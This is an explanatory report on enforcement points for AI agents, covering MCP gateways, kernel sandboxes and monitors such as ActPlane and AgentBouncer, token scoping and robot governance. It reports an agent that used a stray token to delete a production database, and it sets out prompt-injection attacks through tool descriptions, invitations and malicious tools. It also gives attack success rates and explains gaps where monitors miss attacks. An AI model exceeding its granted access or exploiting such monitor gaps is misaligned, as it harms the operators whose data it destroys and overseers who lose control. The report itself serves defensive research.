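Giving the agent the full list is faster when there are few tools, because it doesn't spend turns searching. With a large set, the model has to process every description again on each turn, so searching is faster and uses far fewer tokens. Each result comes from a single run, so the two-point differences in completed tasks mean little, but the differences in time and tokens are far too large to be noise.

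The gateways differed in how many attacks succeeded almost entirely because of attacks that put malicious text in the tools themselves. When a gateway shows the model fewer tool descriptions, the model is less likely to read such text. Bifrost also shortens the descriptions, which removed some of the attackers' instructions. About 20% of these attacks succeeded through Bifrost, compared with 41% through Enkrypt. The choice of gateway made almost no difference when the attack was in the user's prompt or in data that a tool returned. Every gateway ran in its default configuration, so the experiment compared ways of presenting tools and did not test how well a carefully written policy would block harmful calls.

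Attack rates can also be low because the agent barely works. With the weaker GPT-5.1 and OpenAI's own harness, only 11.3% of indirect attacks succeeded through Enkrypt, but the agent completed only 23.3% of ordinary tasks. It often skipped the search and called tools by names it had made up. An agent that invents names might occasionally guess the name of a hidden tool, although AWS argues that hiding a forbidden tool eliminates a class of risk because a model can't attempt to call a tool it doesn't know exists. AgentCore both filters the tool list and checks every call, and operators should rely on the check rather than the filter.

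## Checks in the operating system and at the edge of a sandbox

If a coding agent runs `python cleanup.py`, the script might clear a temporary folder or delete the shop's customer records. The harness receives only the command, and an MCP gateway receives nothing.

The operating system receives much more. Its core, the kernel, controls the disk, the network and the starting of programs. An ordinary program can't use any of these directly, so it has to ask the kernel, and each request is a system call. In simplified form, running the script might produce these four:

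```
execve("/usr/bin/python3", "cleanup.py")
open("/home/ana/shop/settings.json", read)
unlink("/home/ana/shop/customers.db")
connect(203.0.113.20, port 443)
```

The first starts Python, the second opens a settings file, the third deletes a database file and the fourth contacts a server. The kernel would receive the same kinds of request if the script were in another language or started a second program to do the work. Pirch and colleagues point out that nearly every attempt to read stored data on such a system goes through a single system call, `read`, whereas each of an agent's tools may handle files in its own way.

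A sandbox sets limits in advance on the files and networks a program can reach, and the kernel blocks access to anything outside them. A monitor instead checks each operation when the program attempts it, and can take earlier operations into account. For example, a sandbox that lets an agent write to a project folder also lets it save untested code there, while a monitor could first check whether the tests had passed.

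A monitor can prevent an operation only if it finishes its check before the kernel carries out the operation. If it is notified afterwards, it can end the program and raise an alarm, but a file deleted in one system call is already gone.

### Sandbox defaults in Claude Code and Codex

The sandbox in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is on by default, according to the company's *Agent approvals & security*. Anthropic leaves the sandbox in Claude Code off until a user or an organization turns it on.

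| | Claude Code's sandbox | Codex on a developer's machine |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
| What it covers | Shell commands and the processes they start | Commands the model generates and the processes they start |
| Where commands can write | The working folder and a temporary folder | The workspace, which includes temporary folders |
| Network | Closed, with a prompt when a command needs a new domain | Off, and commands that need it require approval |
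| Read-only areas inside the writable folder | Claude Code's settings, git hooks and shell startup files, among others | The `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders |

The read-only areas stop a command from editing the files that control the agent's later permissions. The network limit also solves the problem of forcing traffic through a gateway. On Linux, a sandboxed command in Claude Code has no network connection except through a proxy on the same machine, so a program that ignores the proxy can't connect. The proxy normally checks only the host name, and Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can allow data to leak.

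Reading is less restricted. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain credentials. PocketOS's agent could still have found the token in this sandbox, and the network limit would have helped only if Railway wasn't an approved domain. Anthropic argues that the file and network limits depend on each other, because a compromised agent could send out the keys it can read if the network were open, or change the system to give itself a network connection if file access were open.

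Claude Code's sandbox can also fail open. If a required component is missing, commands run without the sandbox unless the operator has set `failIfUnavailable`. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, usually with the user's approval, though a second setting prevents this. On Windows, commands run without a sandbox unless the user runs Claude Code inside the Linux subsystem.

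Even when it works, this sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's file tools, MCP servers on the same machine and hooks run outside it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists ways to enclose the whole agent, including a wrapper that uses the same operating-system features, a container, and a virtual machine with its own kernel. It tells users to choose one whenever they skip permission prompts. It also warns that an enclosed agent can still leak whatever it can read if it has network access, and can still damage the project if it can write to the project folder.

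Credentials are easier to protect if the agent never has them. The cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while it sets up the environment, then removes them before the agent starts. When OpenAI uses Codex itself, it allows connections to expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

### Agents compared with operating systems

Sandboxes came from operating systems, and Pirch and colleagues argue that agent builders should borrow much more from them. In their comparison, the model corresponds to a user whom an attacker can deceive, the harness to the kernel, tools to system calls, and the model's context to a program's memory. A kernel is supposed to enforce its protections even if an attacker has deceived the user, and the researchers want a harness to do the same, whatever text has reached the model.

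Some defences, including sandboxes and network filters, transfer directly to agents, while others need adapting. An operating system gives each running program its own memory, but the agents in the study put the output of every tool into one shared context, where one tool's output can influence how the agent uses the next. The comparison is weakest for data execution prevention, which stops a processor from running code from memory set aside for data. No reliable equivalent exists for a language model, because it receives instructions and data as the same kind of text.

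The study ran 16 attacks against OpenClaw and three similar agents, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, 11 worked on NemoClaw, and seven each worked on IronClaw and Nanobot, where a few didn't apply. Sandboxes clearly helped against the five attacks that tried to reach protected files, settings or secrets. All five worked on OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. One worked on NemoClaw, one on IronClaw, and none on Nanobot, whose optional sandbox the researchers had switched on.

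These counts come from runs with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. With GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw worked without rewording. The researchers didn't try to adapt the rest, so the lower count may be due more to the prompts than to OpenClaw's security. On IronClaw, six of the original seven still worked.

### What projects ask of their agents

Many rules for coding agents are about the order of events, which a sandbox doesn't track. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects had written for their agents. Language models split the files into 2,116 statements and labeled them, and people checked a sample of 100. Of the statements, 1,361 (about 64%) were policies that require, forbid or set conditions on an action. The rest described the project.

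Seventeen percent of the policies concerned only the agent's reasoning or style, such as explaining a change before making it. Another 38% required checking a file's contents. Policies that could be checked from a single operation, such as a ban on pushing code directly to the main branch, made up 29%. The remaining 16%, such as "run the tests before committing" (a commit saves a set of changes to the project's history), required a record of several operations. At least one of these policies appeared in 81% of the projects.

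An operating-system monitor could therefore enforce a little under half of the policies, 607 in all. But most policies can't be turned into monitor rules as written. For example, "Run the tests" doesn't specify a command, and the right command depends on the project. Only 26% of the policies that a system could check at all contained everything needed to write a rule. Among those about several operations, the share was only 5%.

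ActPlane, the monitor that came out of this study, lets an agent turn such policies into precise rules, because the agent has already read the project. Rules loaded before the agent starts have higher authority, and the agent can add restrictions to them but can't remove or weaken any. An agent under an attacker's influence could leave out its own rules, so only the rules loaded beforehand protect against a compromised agent. The researchers regard the agent's own rules as help for an agent that is cooperative but makes mistakes.

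### No commit until the tests pass

In ActPlane's language, a rule for a Python project might read:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"
rule test-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
    unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
    since write "src/**"
  because "Run pytest, then commit again"
```

The first line labels the process that runs Claude AGENT, and processes that Claude starts inherit the label. The rule ends any labelled process that runs `git commit`, unless the test program `pytest` has finished successfully since the last change to a file in the `src` folder.

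Suppose the agent runs the tests and they pass. It then edits a file in `src`, which makes the test result out of date, and runs a release script that includes a commit. A hook that searches the agent's commands for `git commit` would find only the name of the script. ActPlane detects that git has started, finds the AGENT label and the outdated result, and stops git. The harness can then pass the last line of the rule to the model as an explanation.

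With `kill`, ActPlane acts after the operation. Here the operation is the start of git, so ActPlane will probably stop git before the commit is complete. `kill` would not help against a deletion that takes one system call. For such deletions, ActPlane has `block`, which refuses the operation before it happens. A third effect, `notify`, only sends the agent a message.

Labels can also follow data. If L(x) is the set of labels on x, ActPlane updates it at every read and write:

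read: L(process) ← L(process) ∪ L(file)

write: L(file) ← L(file) ∪ L(process)

Suppose a policy puts the label SECRET on `.env`, a file where developers often keep credentials. A program that reads `.env` gets the label. If it writes a summary to `notes.txt`, that file gets the label too, and so does the next program that reads it. A rule can then refuse that second program a network connection, even though it never opened `.env`. The label means only that secret data may have reached the program. ActPlane doesn't inspect the contents, so it would refuse the connection even if the notes contained nothing secret.

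### How well ActPlane worked

The main test used 38 rules from the projects and 190 recorded tasks, 114 of which broke a rule. Some violations were in the agent's own commands, and others were inside scripts or behind harmless-looking starting points. ActPlane produced the right outcome in 75.8% of all cases. A language model that judged each tool call, a set of text patterns, and a system that tracked data between tools each scored between 45% and 49%. These three did about as well as ActPlane on open violations but missed almost all of the best-hidden ones.

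The score measures compliance rather than prevention. The language model that graded the results counted a violation as handled if the agent learned of it and tried to comply, even if the action had already happened. When an agent translated all 607 enforceable policies into ActPlane's language, 66% of the clauses only sent a message. ActPlane also wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 harmless cases, nearly always because a rule was too broad.

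Without explanations, ActPlane detected almost as many violations, but the number of correct outcomes fell from 86 to 27. A bare "permission denied" doesn't include any information about what the agent should do differently.

Zheng and colleagues measured prevention more directly with 361 workplace tasks that could lead to harm, such as sending out credentials or wiping a system's configuration. Before each task, GPT-5.5 wrote rules from the task description alone, and the agent couldn't weaken them. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks the agent had handled safely without it. The test was easier than many real situations because the tasks called for the harmful action, so GPT-5.5 could often identify the danger from the description.

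The 28 failures were of three kinds. In some, the harm was a chat message, which left no trace that the operating system could recognize. In others, the harm was in the contents of a file. In the rest, the harm happened inside another service, as a file upload or a database change, where ActPlane's checks did not reach.

ActPlane slowed programs only slightly. With 32 rules, it added 1.9% to the running time of a replayed agent session and 6.5% to that of a Linux kernel build, which constantly opens and writes files. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. No rule was triggered in these measurements, so they don't include the time an agent needs to correct itself.

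### A tool that does more than it says

ActPlane can only stop dangers that someone has anticipated and written a rule for. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) is designed to stop operations that nobody thought to forbid. In one of its examples, an attacker supplies a tool called `validate_patch`, which correctly checks whether a proposed code change is in the right format but also deletes `/etc/gshadow`, a system file that holds group passwords. The tool call and its output both look normal, so a check in the harness or a gateway would not detect the deletion.

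When the tool tries to delete the file, the kernel pauses the system call until AgentBouncer returns a decision. AgentBouncer blocks only the deletion, so the file remains and the tool finishes its format check. The agent then completes its task.

A single coding task led to 28,167 such decisions on average, far too many to send to a language model. AgentBouncer therefore tries the cheapest ways of deciding first:

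1. It looks for an identical request that the model has already judged during the same run, and repeats that answer.
2. It consults a profile of 60 preset permissions, for example to run standard system programs.
3. It checks whether the model has already approved everything in the folder concerned.
4. If none of these settles the matter, it asks the model.

The profile handled 96.7% of the requests and the two stores of earlier answers handled 3.3%, so the model judged only about eight per task. Joos and Pradel estimate that sending the model every request would have taken more than 25 hours and cost about $13 per task.

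The model receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for it and the requested operation. It must refuse any unsafe operation, however useful. For everything else, the less clearly the task needs the operation, the surer the model must be that it is safe. Adding a line to `.bashrc`, a file of commands that runs whenever a command line opens, makes sense if the user asked to change the command-line settings but is suspicious if the user asked to update the documentation.

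Joos and Pradel tested attacks on the agent while it worked on real software problems. They combined 85 harmful goals with four methods of attack, for a total of 340 attacks. The attacker could add instructions to the task, supply a malicious tool, leave a malicious script on the machine, or hide code in the project that would run during the project's tests.

| Defence | When it acts | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
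|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| AgentSpec's written rules | Before a tool call | 28.82% | 63.53% |
| Llama Guard, a safety model, on each tool call | Before a tool call | 11.47% | 1.18% |
| AgentSentinel | After an operation | 33.82% | 76.47% |
| AgentBouncer | Before an operation | 10.59% | 72.94% |
| AgentBouncer without its model | Before an operation | 0.00% | 8.24% |

The task-completion figures all come from the same 85 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. Llama Guard stopped almost as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but only by blocking most of the agent's work. AgentSpec's rules, which Joos and Pradel had to adapt to a different agent, did well against openly harmful commands but let through 89% of the attacks that used a malicious tool, compared with 7% for AgentBouncer.

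AgentSentinel uses a language model to examine operations that have already happened, and ends the program if it finds one unsafe, so it can act too late to prevent damage. In the `validate_patch` example, it correctly identified the deletion, but the file was already gone. Another 24 attacks did all their damage before AgentSentinel ended the program, and 37 had a partial effect, such as a request that reached the attacker with some of its data missing.

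AgentBouncer added an average of 47 seconds and $0.0036 to a task that otherwise took about a minute and cost about one cent. That is a long delay if someone is watching the screen, but not if the agent is running unattended. AgentBouncer refused at least one operation in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but most programs continued without the refused operation, and it caused 0.25% of harmless calls to fail.

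The preset profile in the last row of the table didn't let the agent write to the project it was supposed to repair, which any ordinary coding sandbox would allow. That row is therefore weak evidence that fixed limits can't work for coding agents. A sandbox like the one in Codex would have been a fairer comparison, but the study doesn't include one.

### The attacks that still succeeded

Thirty-six of the 340 attacks succeeded against AgentBouncer. If attempts were independent, ten of them would give an attacker about a 67% chance of at least one success, which is far too high when the harm is irreversible.

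The attacks fell into 17 categories of 20 each, and none succeeded in 11 of them. All 36 successful attacks were in the other six, where the success rate was 30%. Most of them did something that wasn't clearly harmful by itself, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. When an attack tried to read a configuration file and then send it to a stranger's server, the model often allowed the first step but always refused the second.

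The figure therefore doesn't mean that one deletion in ten gets through. It also doesn't show that deletions are safe, because the study reports no tests with an attacker who adapts to the model's reasoning. With AgentBouncer, about 14% of attacks succeeded when the attacker could add text to the task, which the model reads, compared with 7% of other attacks. AgentBouncer's stored answers caused two of the successful attacks, including one where the model had approved a harmless system folder and thereby everything inside it.

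An operator can better prevent irreversible harm by adding fixed refusals to AgentBouncer's profile than by relying on the model. These refusals override the profile's permissions and apply without consulting the model. Joos and Pradel left them out of the default profile to avoid tailoring it to attacks they knew about. An operator doesn't have that concern and can forbid any change to the folder that holds the backups. Keeping the backups on a machine the agent can't reach would be safer still.

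### A path or an address, but no purpose

A system call contains little information about why a program made it. When a program opens a connection, the kernel receives a numerical address and a port. Downloading a software package and sending stolen data to an attacker can both appear as an encrypted connection to port 443. AgentSentinel had to classify connections without the full web address or the contents, and it labeled the attacker's server safe in 32 of 100 network attacks. AgentBouncer made this error in two, because it sends web traffic through a proxy that decrypts it.

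Writing to files raises a similar problem. Of the 20 attacks that wrote malicious commands to `.bashrc`, five succeeded because AgentBouncer's model received the file's name but not the text being written to it. Including the text would help, but the model would then be reading what an attacker wrote.

A monitor in the kernel also can't identify which tool call an operation belongs to, a limitation noted in *guardscope* (2026), which tested ActPlane and other controls. AgentBouncer works around this by having the harness send it the start and end of each call, along with the user's task. Its decisions therefore depend heavily on information from the harness, and an operator who wants the same result has to connect the monitor to the harness.

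Even with that connection, some wrong actions look the same as right ones at every level below the task. When the shop's agent issues a refund, it makes the same kinds of system call for €900 as for €90. When it emails an order confirmation, its mail program contacts the same server whether the message is for the customer or a stranger. A decrypting proxy could read the recipient's address, but it would have to look up the order to check that the address is the customer's.

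Pirch and colleagues found this weakness in all four agents they tested. The agents were built to reply to people who wrote to them, but the researchers got each one to send an unrequested message to someone else. One of the four, NemoClaw, ran entirely inside a sandbox with a network filter. Its message went through the same chat service as its replies, so blocking the connection would also have stopped the replies.

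## Checks at the service that carries out the action

Every refund from the shop's agent ends at the payment service, whether the request came through a hook, a gateway or a script that nobody inspected, so a check there is the hardest to bypass. Databases, cloud platforms and robot controllers are in the same position for the actions they carry out. These services usually lack context, and a check there often has only the identity of whoever holds the credential. Surapani and colleagues compare six places for a check and conclude that those nearer the resource are harder to bypass but have less information about the task.

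### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics in a file there called STAT, so the staff had allowed it to write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user entered BILL as that file, which was where Tymshare kept its billing information in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

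The compiler had its own permission for the statistics and the user's permissions for the debugging output, but no way to specify which it was using. This is another case of ambient authority, where the system allows a request if the program's identity permits it, regardless of who the program is acting for.

The obvious fixes didn't work well. The compiler couldn't refuse all writes to SYSX, because some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. If it refused only writes to BILL, someone would have to update the compiler for each new sensitive file. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

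An agent that reads a stranger's email and pays an invoice with the shop's key has the same problem, with the email in place of the file name and the key in place of the compiler's permission. Surapani and colleagues add that an agent's choices are probabilistic and that the harmful request is hidden in a document rather than passed as an explicit argument. PocketOS's agent was a simpler case because there is no public evidence that anyone tricked it, but it also used authority granted for another purpose.

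Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and grants permission to use it. The compiler would have one for STAT, and the user would supply another for the debugging file. A user without a capability for BILL could not supply BILL as the debugging file. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) rejects the common objection that nobody can revoke such permissions later.

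Giving an agent only the capabilities it needs for a job limits the damage it can do. On a staging job that doesn't need production storage, for example, the agent would have no access to that storage. *Security Like It's 1977*, an article by the security vendor Semgrep, recommends capabilities for agents, but its claim of "No confused deputies" is too strong for a language model. If an agent holds one capability for reading email and another for making payments, instructions in an email could still lead it to make a payment. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies capabilities from end to end.

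### Limits on a token

Most services use tokens instead, and can limit a token by resource, operation or time.

Limiting the token to staging would have protected PocketOS's production volume, but a token for managing production web addresses would have needed to be limited to certain operations, which Railway's ordinary API tokens don't allow. In *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes*, a September 2026 report, the Railway customer 0xsikipon found that Railway's narrowest token can create and delete volumes but can't rename them, because the rename request doesn't include the environment, which the server needs to check the token. The customer's only workaround was a broader token, so blocking a harmless operation on a narrow token pushes people towards more dangerous credentials.

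Applications can also connect to Railway through OAuth, a standard that lets users grant limited access without sharing a password. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists viewer, member and admin roles for workspaces the user selects. A viewer presumably can't delete a volume, but each role still covers many operations.

Another cloud provider, Akamai, would have refused a token limited to web addresses, because its *Delete a volume* page lists a specific permission for writing to volumes. The same page warns that the deletion "cannot be undone", so a mistaken deletion would be permanent even if the token's permissions were narrow.

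Limits on which operations a token can perform also depend on the service checking them wherever those operations can happen, so Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation applies inside a service too. DigitalOcean warned customers that a token allowed to create servers but not tags could still create a tag when requesting a new server. The company planned to close the gap in April 2025.

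A time limit helps most with forgotten tokens. Access tokens from Railway's OAuth system expire after one hour, and an expired token in an unrelated file would have been useless to PocketOS's agent. But the deletion took only nine seconds, so expiry offers little protection from an agent with a fresh token. According to Railway's support bot in *OAuth deploy flow failing on project token creation*, OAuth tokens also can't create project tokens, because a project token would keep working after the user had revoked the application's access.

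### Brokers and chains of delegation

A credential broker holds the secret and adds it to a request after the request leaves the agent. A gateway can do the same for the tools behind it. If PocketOS had used a broker and kept no other copy of the token on the machine, its agent would have found no token to use.

A broker that added the account token to every request for Railway would have protected the token, but the agent could still have deleted the database volume. The broker therefore has to check what each request does, which makes it another enforcement point. Surapani and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement in which the agent starts with an identity that only proves which program it is, and receives authority for a particular action after a policy check. PocketOS's agent would have had to request permission to delete a volume, and a rule could have refused the request without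 any other information about the job.

Users may also share logins when a service doesn't let them delegate access. A report from the Decentralized Identity Foundation describes Bob, who can use Alice's file and wants to give Carol access. If only Alice can grant it and she is away, Bob will probably share his own login. Carol then has all of Bob's permissions, and the system can't tell them apart.

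Macaroons, a type of token, let Bob pass on less than he has. Anyone who holds one can add restrictions, but can't remove those already there. In simplified form, the service starts with a secret key k and computes a signature for the token's identifier. Each added restriction cᵢ produces a new signature from the previous one:

s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

HMAC is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose a main agent adds the restrictions "staging only" and "no deletions" to a credential, then gives it to a helper with only the final signature. The helper can't recover the earlier signatures, so it can't drop either restriction. The service, which knows the secret key k, repeats the calculation to verify the signature and checks that the request meets every restriction.

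The service also can't enforce a restriction such as "staging only" unless it records which volumes belong to staging. Surapani and colleagues discuss newer tokens that also identify each agent in the delegation chain, but they point out that a signature proves only that a key was used to approve the delegation, not that the person wanted the particular action that followed. In the PocketOS case, the agent found an ordinary token with no chain attached, so a chain would have helped only if Railway had rejected tokens without one.

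Standards cover only part of this. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent for the cheapest flight to Tokyo with a limit of $1,500, and a helper agent is about to charge $847. Existing systems can partly identify the helper and cap the amount. They found no standard way to carry the user's instructions through both agents to the payment service, or to withdraw the authority if the user cancels halfway through.

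### Railway's changes after April 2026

A service can also limit what callers do regardless of their tokens. Railway limits customers on its Pro plan to 50 requests a second, which could slow a bulk export but not a deletion that takes one request. Abdelwahab describes another set of limits, called Guardrails, that an administrator can impose on other members of a workspace. In April 2026 they covered only two ways of exposing a service to the internet. A rule against deleting any volume attached to a production service would have stopped PocketOS's agent, though people who meant to delete such a volume would have to take an extra step.

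Railway instead made the deletion reversible by extending the dashboard's 48-hour delay to the API. It announced the change on 1 May in *Changelog #0288* (2026), writing that a single web request shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays the deletion of backups too. The overpowered token could still have started the deletion, but PocketOS would have had two days to cancel it.

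The delay covers whole volumes, not tables that an agent deletes inside a working database. For those, Railway's list of updates for 15 May includes point-in-time recovery for PostgreSQL, which returns a database to its state at a chosen moment.

Delaying a deletion can cause problems. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer couldn't reinstall a service because the deleted volume still counted towards the storage limit. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, saw the volumes still listed, thought the deletions had failed, and kept repeating them. An agent could easily make the same mistake, so the server should reply that the deletion is pending.

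A delay also gives little protection if the same credential can end it early. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that keeps deleted items for 30 days but lets users empty it immediately. An agent with permission to delete projects and empty the trash could permanently destroy a project in two steps.

Railway emails a restoration link directly to the customer, who can then learn of the deletion even if the agent never mentions it, but someone has to read the email within 48 hours. If Railway had required confirmation on Crane's phone before accepting the request, he could have refused a deletion he hadn't asked for. The confirmation has to go through a channel the agent can't access, because an agent that manages the customer's inbox could use an emailed confirmation link to approve its own request.

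Railway has done less about the tokens themselves. Abdelwahab promised to review the screens where customers create them, so that each token's access would be obvious. In December, Railway's API documentation still described an account token that can do anything its owner can. The company's guide for agents recommends the narrowest token that does the job, but it also tells coding agents on a user's machine to use the session created by Railway's command-line program. In the source code of a June version, the program requests admin access to workspaces and projects, and it stores the session on the machine. Unless the user can narrow that access when logging in, an agent that uses the session has far more power than most jobs need.

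Railway also offers an MCP server that keeps no tokens on disk and lets users select which projects to share. Abdelwahab says its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but whether that is true depends on what the tools can do. Railway's changes have made a mistaken deletion much easier to reverse, but only somewhat less likely.

### What cloud identity systems enforce

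Large cloud providers already check requests from agents. Surapani and colleagues examined Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed service for building agents, in the most detail. Each Bedrock agent runs under a role whose permissions determine which models and data the agent can use. Each function the agent calls has its own rule allowing that role to call it. Google's service can attach a separate credential to each tool, and Microsoft's Azure gives a program its own identity with role-based permissions.

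These controls are real enforcement points. A refund agent whose role doesn't cover the payroll database can't read it, whatever an email tells the agent to do. Bedrock's credentials are short-lived, and its logs attribute each call to a role. But Surapani and colleagues identify four things that the cloud systems leave out:

- The task. The credential doesn't specify which user's request justifies the call.
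- The chain of delegation. The service receives the agent's identity, but not the limits that a person set when handing over the job.
- Limits expressed in ordinary language. A clerk may say "refund only the broken lamp", but the permissions refer to API operations.
- The path. A permission to send email doesn't depend on whether the agent has just read a confidential file.

Bedrock also lets one agent call another. The second agent runs with its own role's permissions, which are not limited to what the user delegated to the first. Unless the shop adds its own check, a clerk who may approve refunds up to €50 could therefore end up using an agent whose role allows up to €100.

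Surapani and colleagues rated Bedrock from its documentation, not from a working deployment. They also rated a hypothetical workflow shared by two organizations with no common identity system or logs. They gave it the lowest rating on all seven of their requirements because each organization could verify only the agent that contacted it directly.

### Robots

When a robot carries out the action, one check beforehand isn't enough, because a person may walk into the robot's path after it starts moving. Qin, Luan and colleagues designed a governance layer that keeps checking until the movement is finished (*Harnessing Embodied Agents*, 2026).

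An agent requests a robot skill, such as grasping an object. Each skill's description lists the permissions it needs, its risk and whether the robot can reverse it. The governance layer first checks whether the skill is allowed in the current environment. It then compares the request with limits on force, speed and location, and with any requirement for human approval. The layer can allow, refuse or modify the request, or refer it to a person. For example, it can approve a grasp near people but reduce the force and speed.

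While the robot moves, a monitor tracks force, speed, repeated attempts, forbidden zones, nearby people and whether the skill achieved its intended result. If someone comes too close, the layer can pause the robot until a person clears it to continue. It can also stop the movement, return the robot to a safe position or give a person control.

Qin and colleagues compared this design with five alternatives in a simulation of a robot arm on a mobile base. Four of the alternatives are shown here.

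| Design | Unauthorized requests blocked | Violations detected during movement | Unsafe movements that continued | Failures recovered from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before movement | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Two-stage filter before movement | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Safety checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| Full governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

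The filter blocked as many unauthorized requests as the full layer but, by design, did nothing once the robot was moving. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how well the monitor would work on a real robot. The simulated monitor detected violations with a probability of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, which the researchers chose for each environment. The average is 0.6, so the 61.3% detection rate mostly reflects their settings. Raising the probability to 1 increased detection to 96.4%, but the researchers expect a more sensitive monitor to raise more false alarms.

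The monitor detected 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close. It looked for people only in the environment designated as shared with humans, one of four used in the trials. The researchers call this a calibration problem. The problem is serious if someone enters an area the operator had classified as empty.

Qin and colleagues also prove that no request can reach the robot without passing both initial checks. The proof assumes that the robot accepts commands only from the governance layer, much as Mandato's tool servers accept connections only from its proxy. In a real installation, engineers would have to make sure this assumption holds for every cable, controller and maintenance tool.

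Failing closed is less straightforward here than for refunds. The design stops the robot if the governance layer fails, but Qin and colleagues warn that stopping can itself cause a failure when timing matters. They leave the fastest reactions, such as reflexive collision avoidance, to the robot's own controller. The two initial checks took less than 0.001 milliseconds in nearly all simulated cases. On a real robot, messages between programs would typically add 0.1 to 0.5 milliseconds per call, which still fits within an arm's usual control cycle of 1 to 10 milliseconds.

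### Is control at the service enough?

If services authorized requests properly, an operator might not need a separate governance layer for agents. The argument is convincing for damage like PocketOS's, because Railway's delay now applies to deletions from any agent, framework or route, without anyone having to judge the agent's intentions.

The argument is weaker when the agent misuses a permission it needs. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a calendar assistant asked to summarize the user's meetings for the week. One invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The email service receives a request with a valid token and an external recipient. Without more information, it must either refuse all external email or allow this message. A check in the software running the agent could block the message, because that software can record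 that the instruction came from an invitation and not from the user. But if a helper agent contacted the email service by a route that bypassed this check, only the service could stop the message.

The salary example also involves two services. The personnel system receives a request to read a salary, and the email service receives a request to send a message. Each request may be legitimate by itself, and neither service can refuse the combination unless the two share information about the task.

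Operators also can't change the services they rent. PocketOS couldn't add a delay to Railway's API. The shop can put limits in its own database, but with payments it is limited to the controls its payment company offers.

A read-only token limited to parcel status records may be enough for an agent that only looks up those statuses. Surapani and colleagues recommend adding checks as the stakes rise. Low-risk reads would need narrow tokens and logging, medium-risk operations would need a check at the server, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders would need fresh approval from a person. The server can enforce the approval requirement, but the person can't judge the request without context from the agent's side, such as the email that prompted it.

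## Which actions each position catches

A check can stop only the actions that pass through it, and it can evaluate them using only the information that arrives with them. Both the actions and the information vary with where an operator puts the check.

| Position | Information available | What it can stop | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy in front of the model | The conversation sent to the model, and the model's reply | A proposed tool call, before the harness receives it | Everything that happens once a tool is running |
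| Harness | The user's request, the run so far, the tool's name and arguments | Any call the harness dispatches | What a program does after it starts |
| MCP gateway | The tool's name, the arguments and the caller's token | Calls that go through the gateway | Commands, direct connections and the request behind a call |
| Outbound web proxy | The destination, and the contents if the proxy decrypts them | Web requests that leave the machine through the proxy | Changes to local files, and the purpose of a request |
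| Operating system | Files, processes and network addresses | Operations that a sandbox limit or a hook covers | The meaning of an operation, and effects inside a remote service |
| Service that carries out the action | The credential, the operation and the service's own records | Every request to that service, by any route | The task, and what the agent did elsewhere |

A proxy in front of the model reads each reply before it reaches the harness and can remove a tool call from it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) compares this position with hooks in the harness and checks on the tool protocol, and calls the three "complementary rather than ranked". The proxy works with many harnesses, but it has to reconstruct each call from raw web traffic, and it can't tell which agent made a request when several share a process.

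The information available about an action can differ depending on where the governance layer sits. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) compares a check on the proposed call with a sandbox. When an agent uploads a report, the check receives the name of the service and the text of the report, while the sandbox receives a network destination. When the agent reads a file, the check receives the path the model wrote, while the sandbox receives the file that the path actually leads to.

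### Context near the model, power near the resource

Throughout the table, checks nearer the resource are harder to bypass but have less information about the task than checks nearer the model, which is the trade-off that Surapani and colleagues found.

A guard beside the model can still lack information it needs, as the example of the calendar invitation and the user's salary shows. The guard receives the recipient's address, but other software has to supply the fact that the instruction came from the invitation. A wrapper around the email tool can block all external recipients, but that would also block external messages the user asked for.

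*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) applies the end-to-end argument, a design principle for computer networks. It says that a function belongs at the endpoints if only they can perform it correctly and completely. Blocking an agent's leaks doesn't meet this condition, because the agent would be enforcing the rule on itself. The paper therefore proposes enforcing the policy in the network, at a point that all traffic has to cross.

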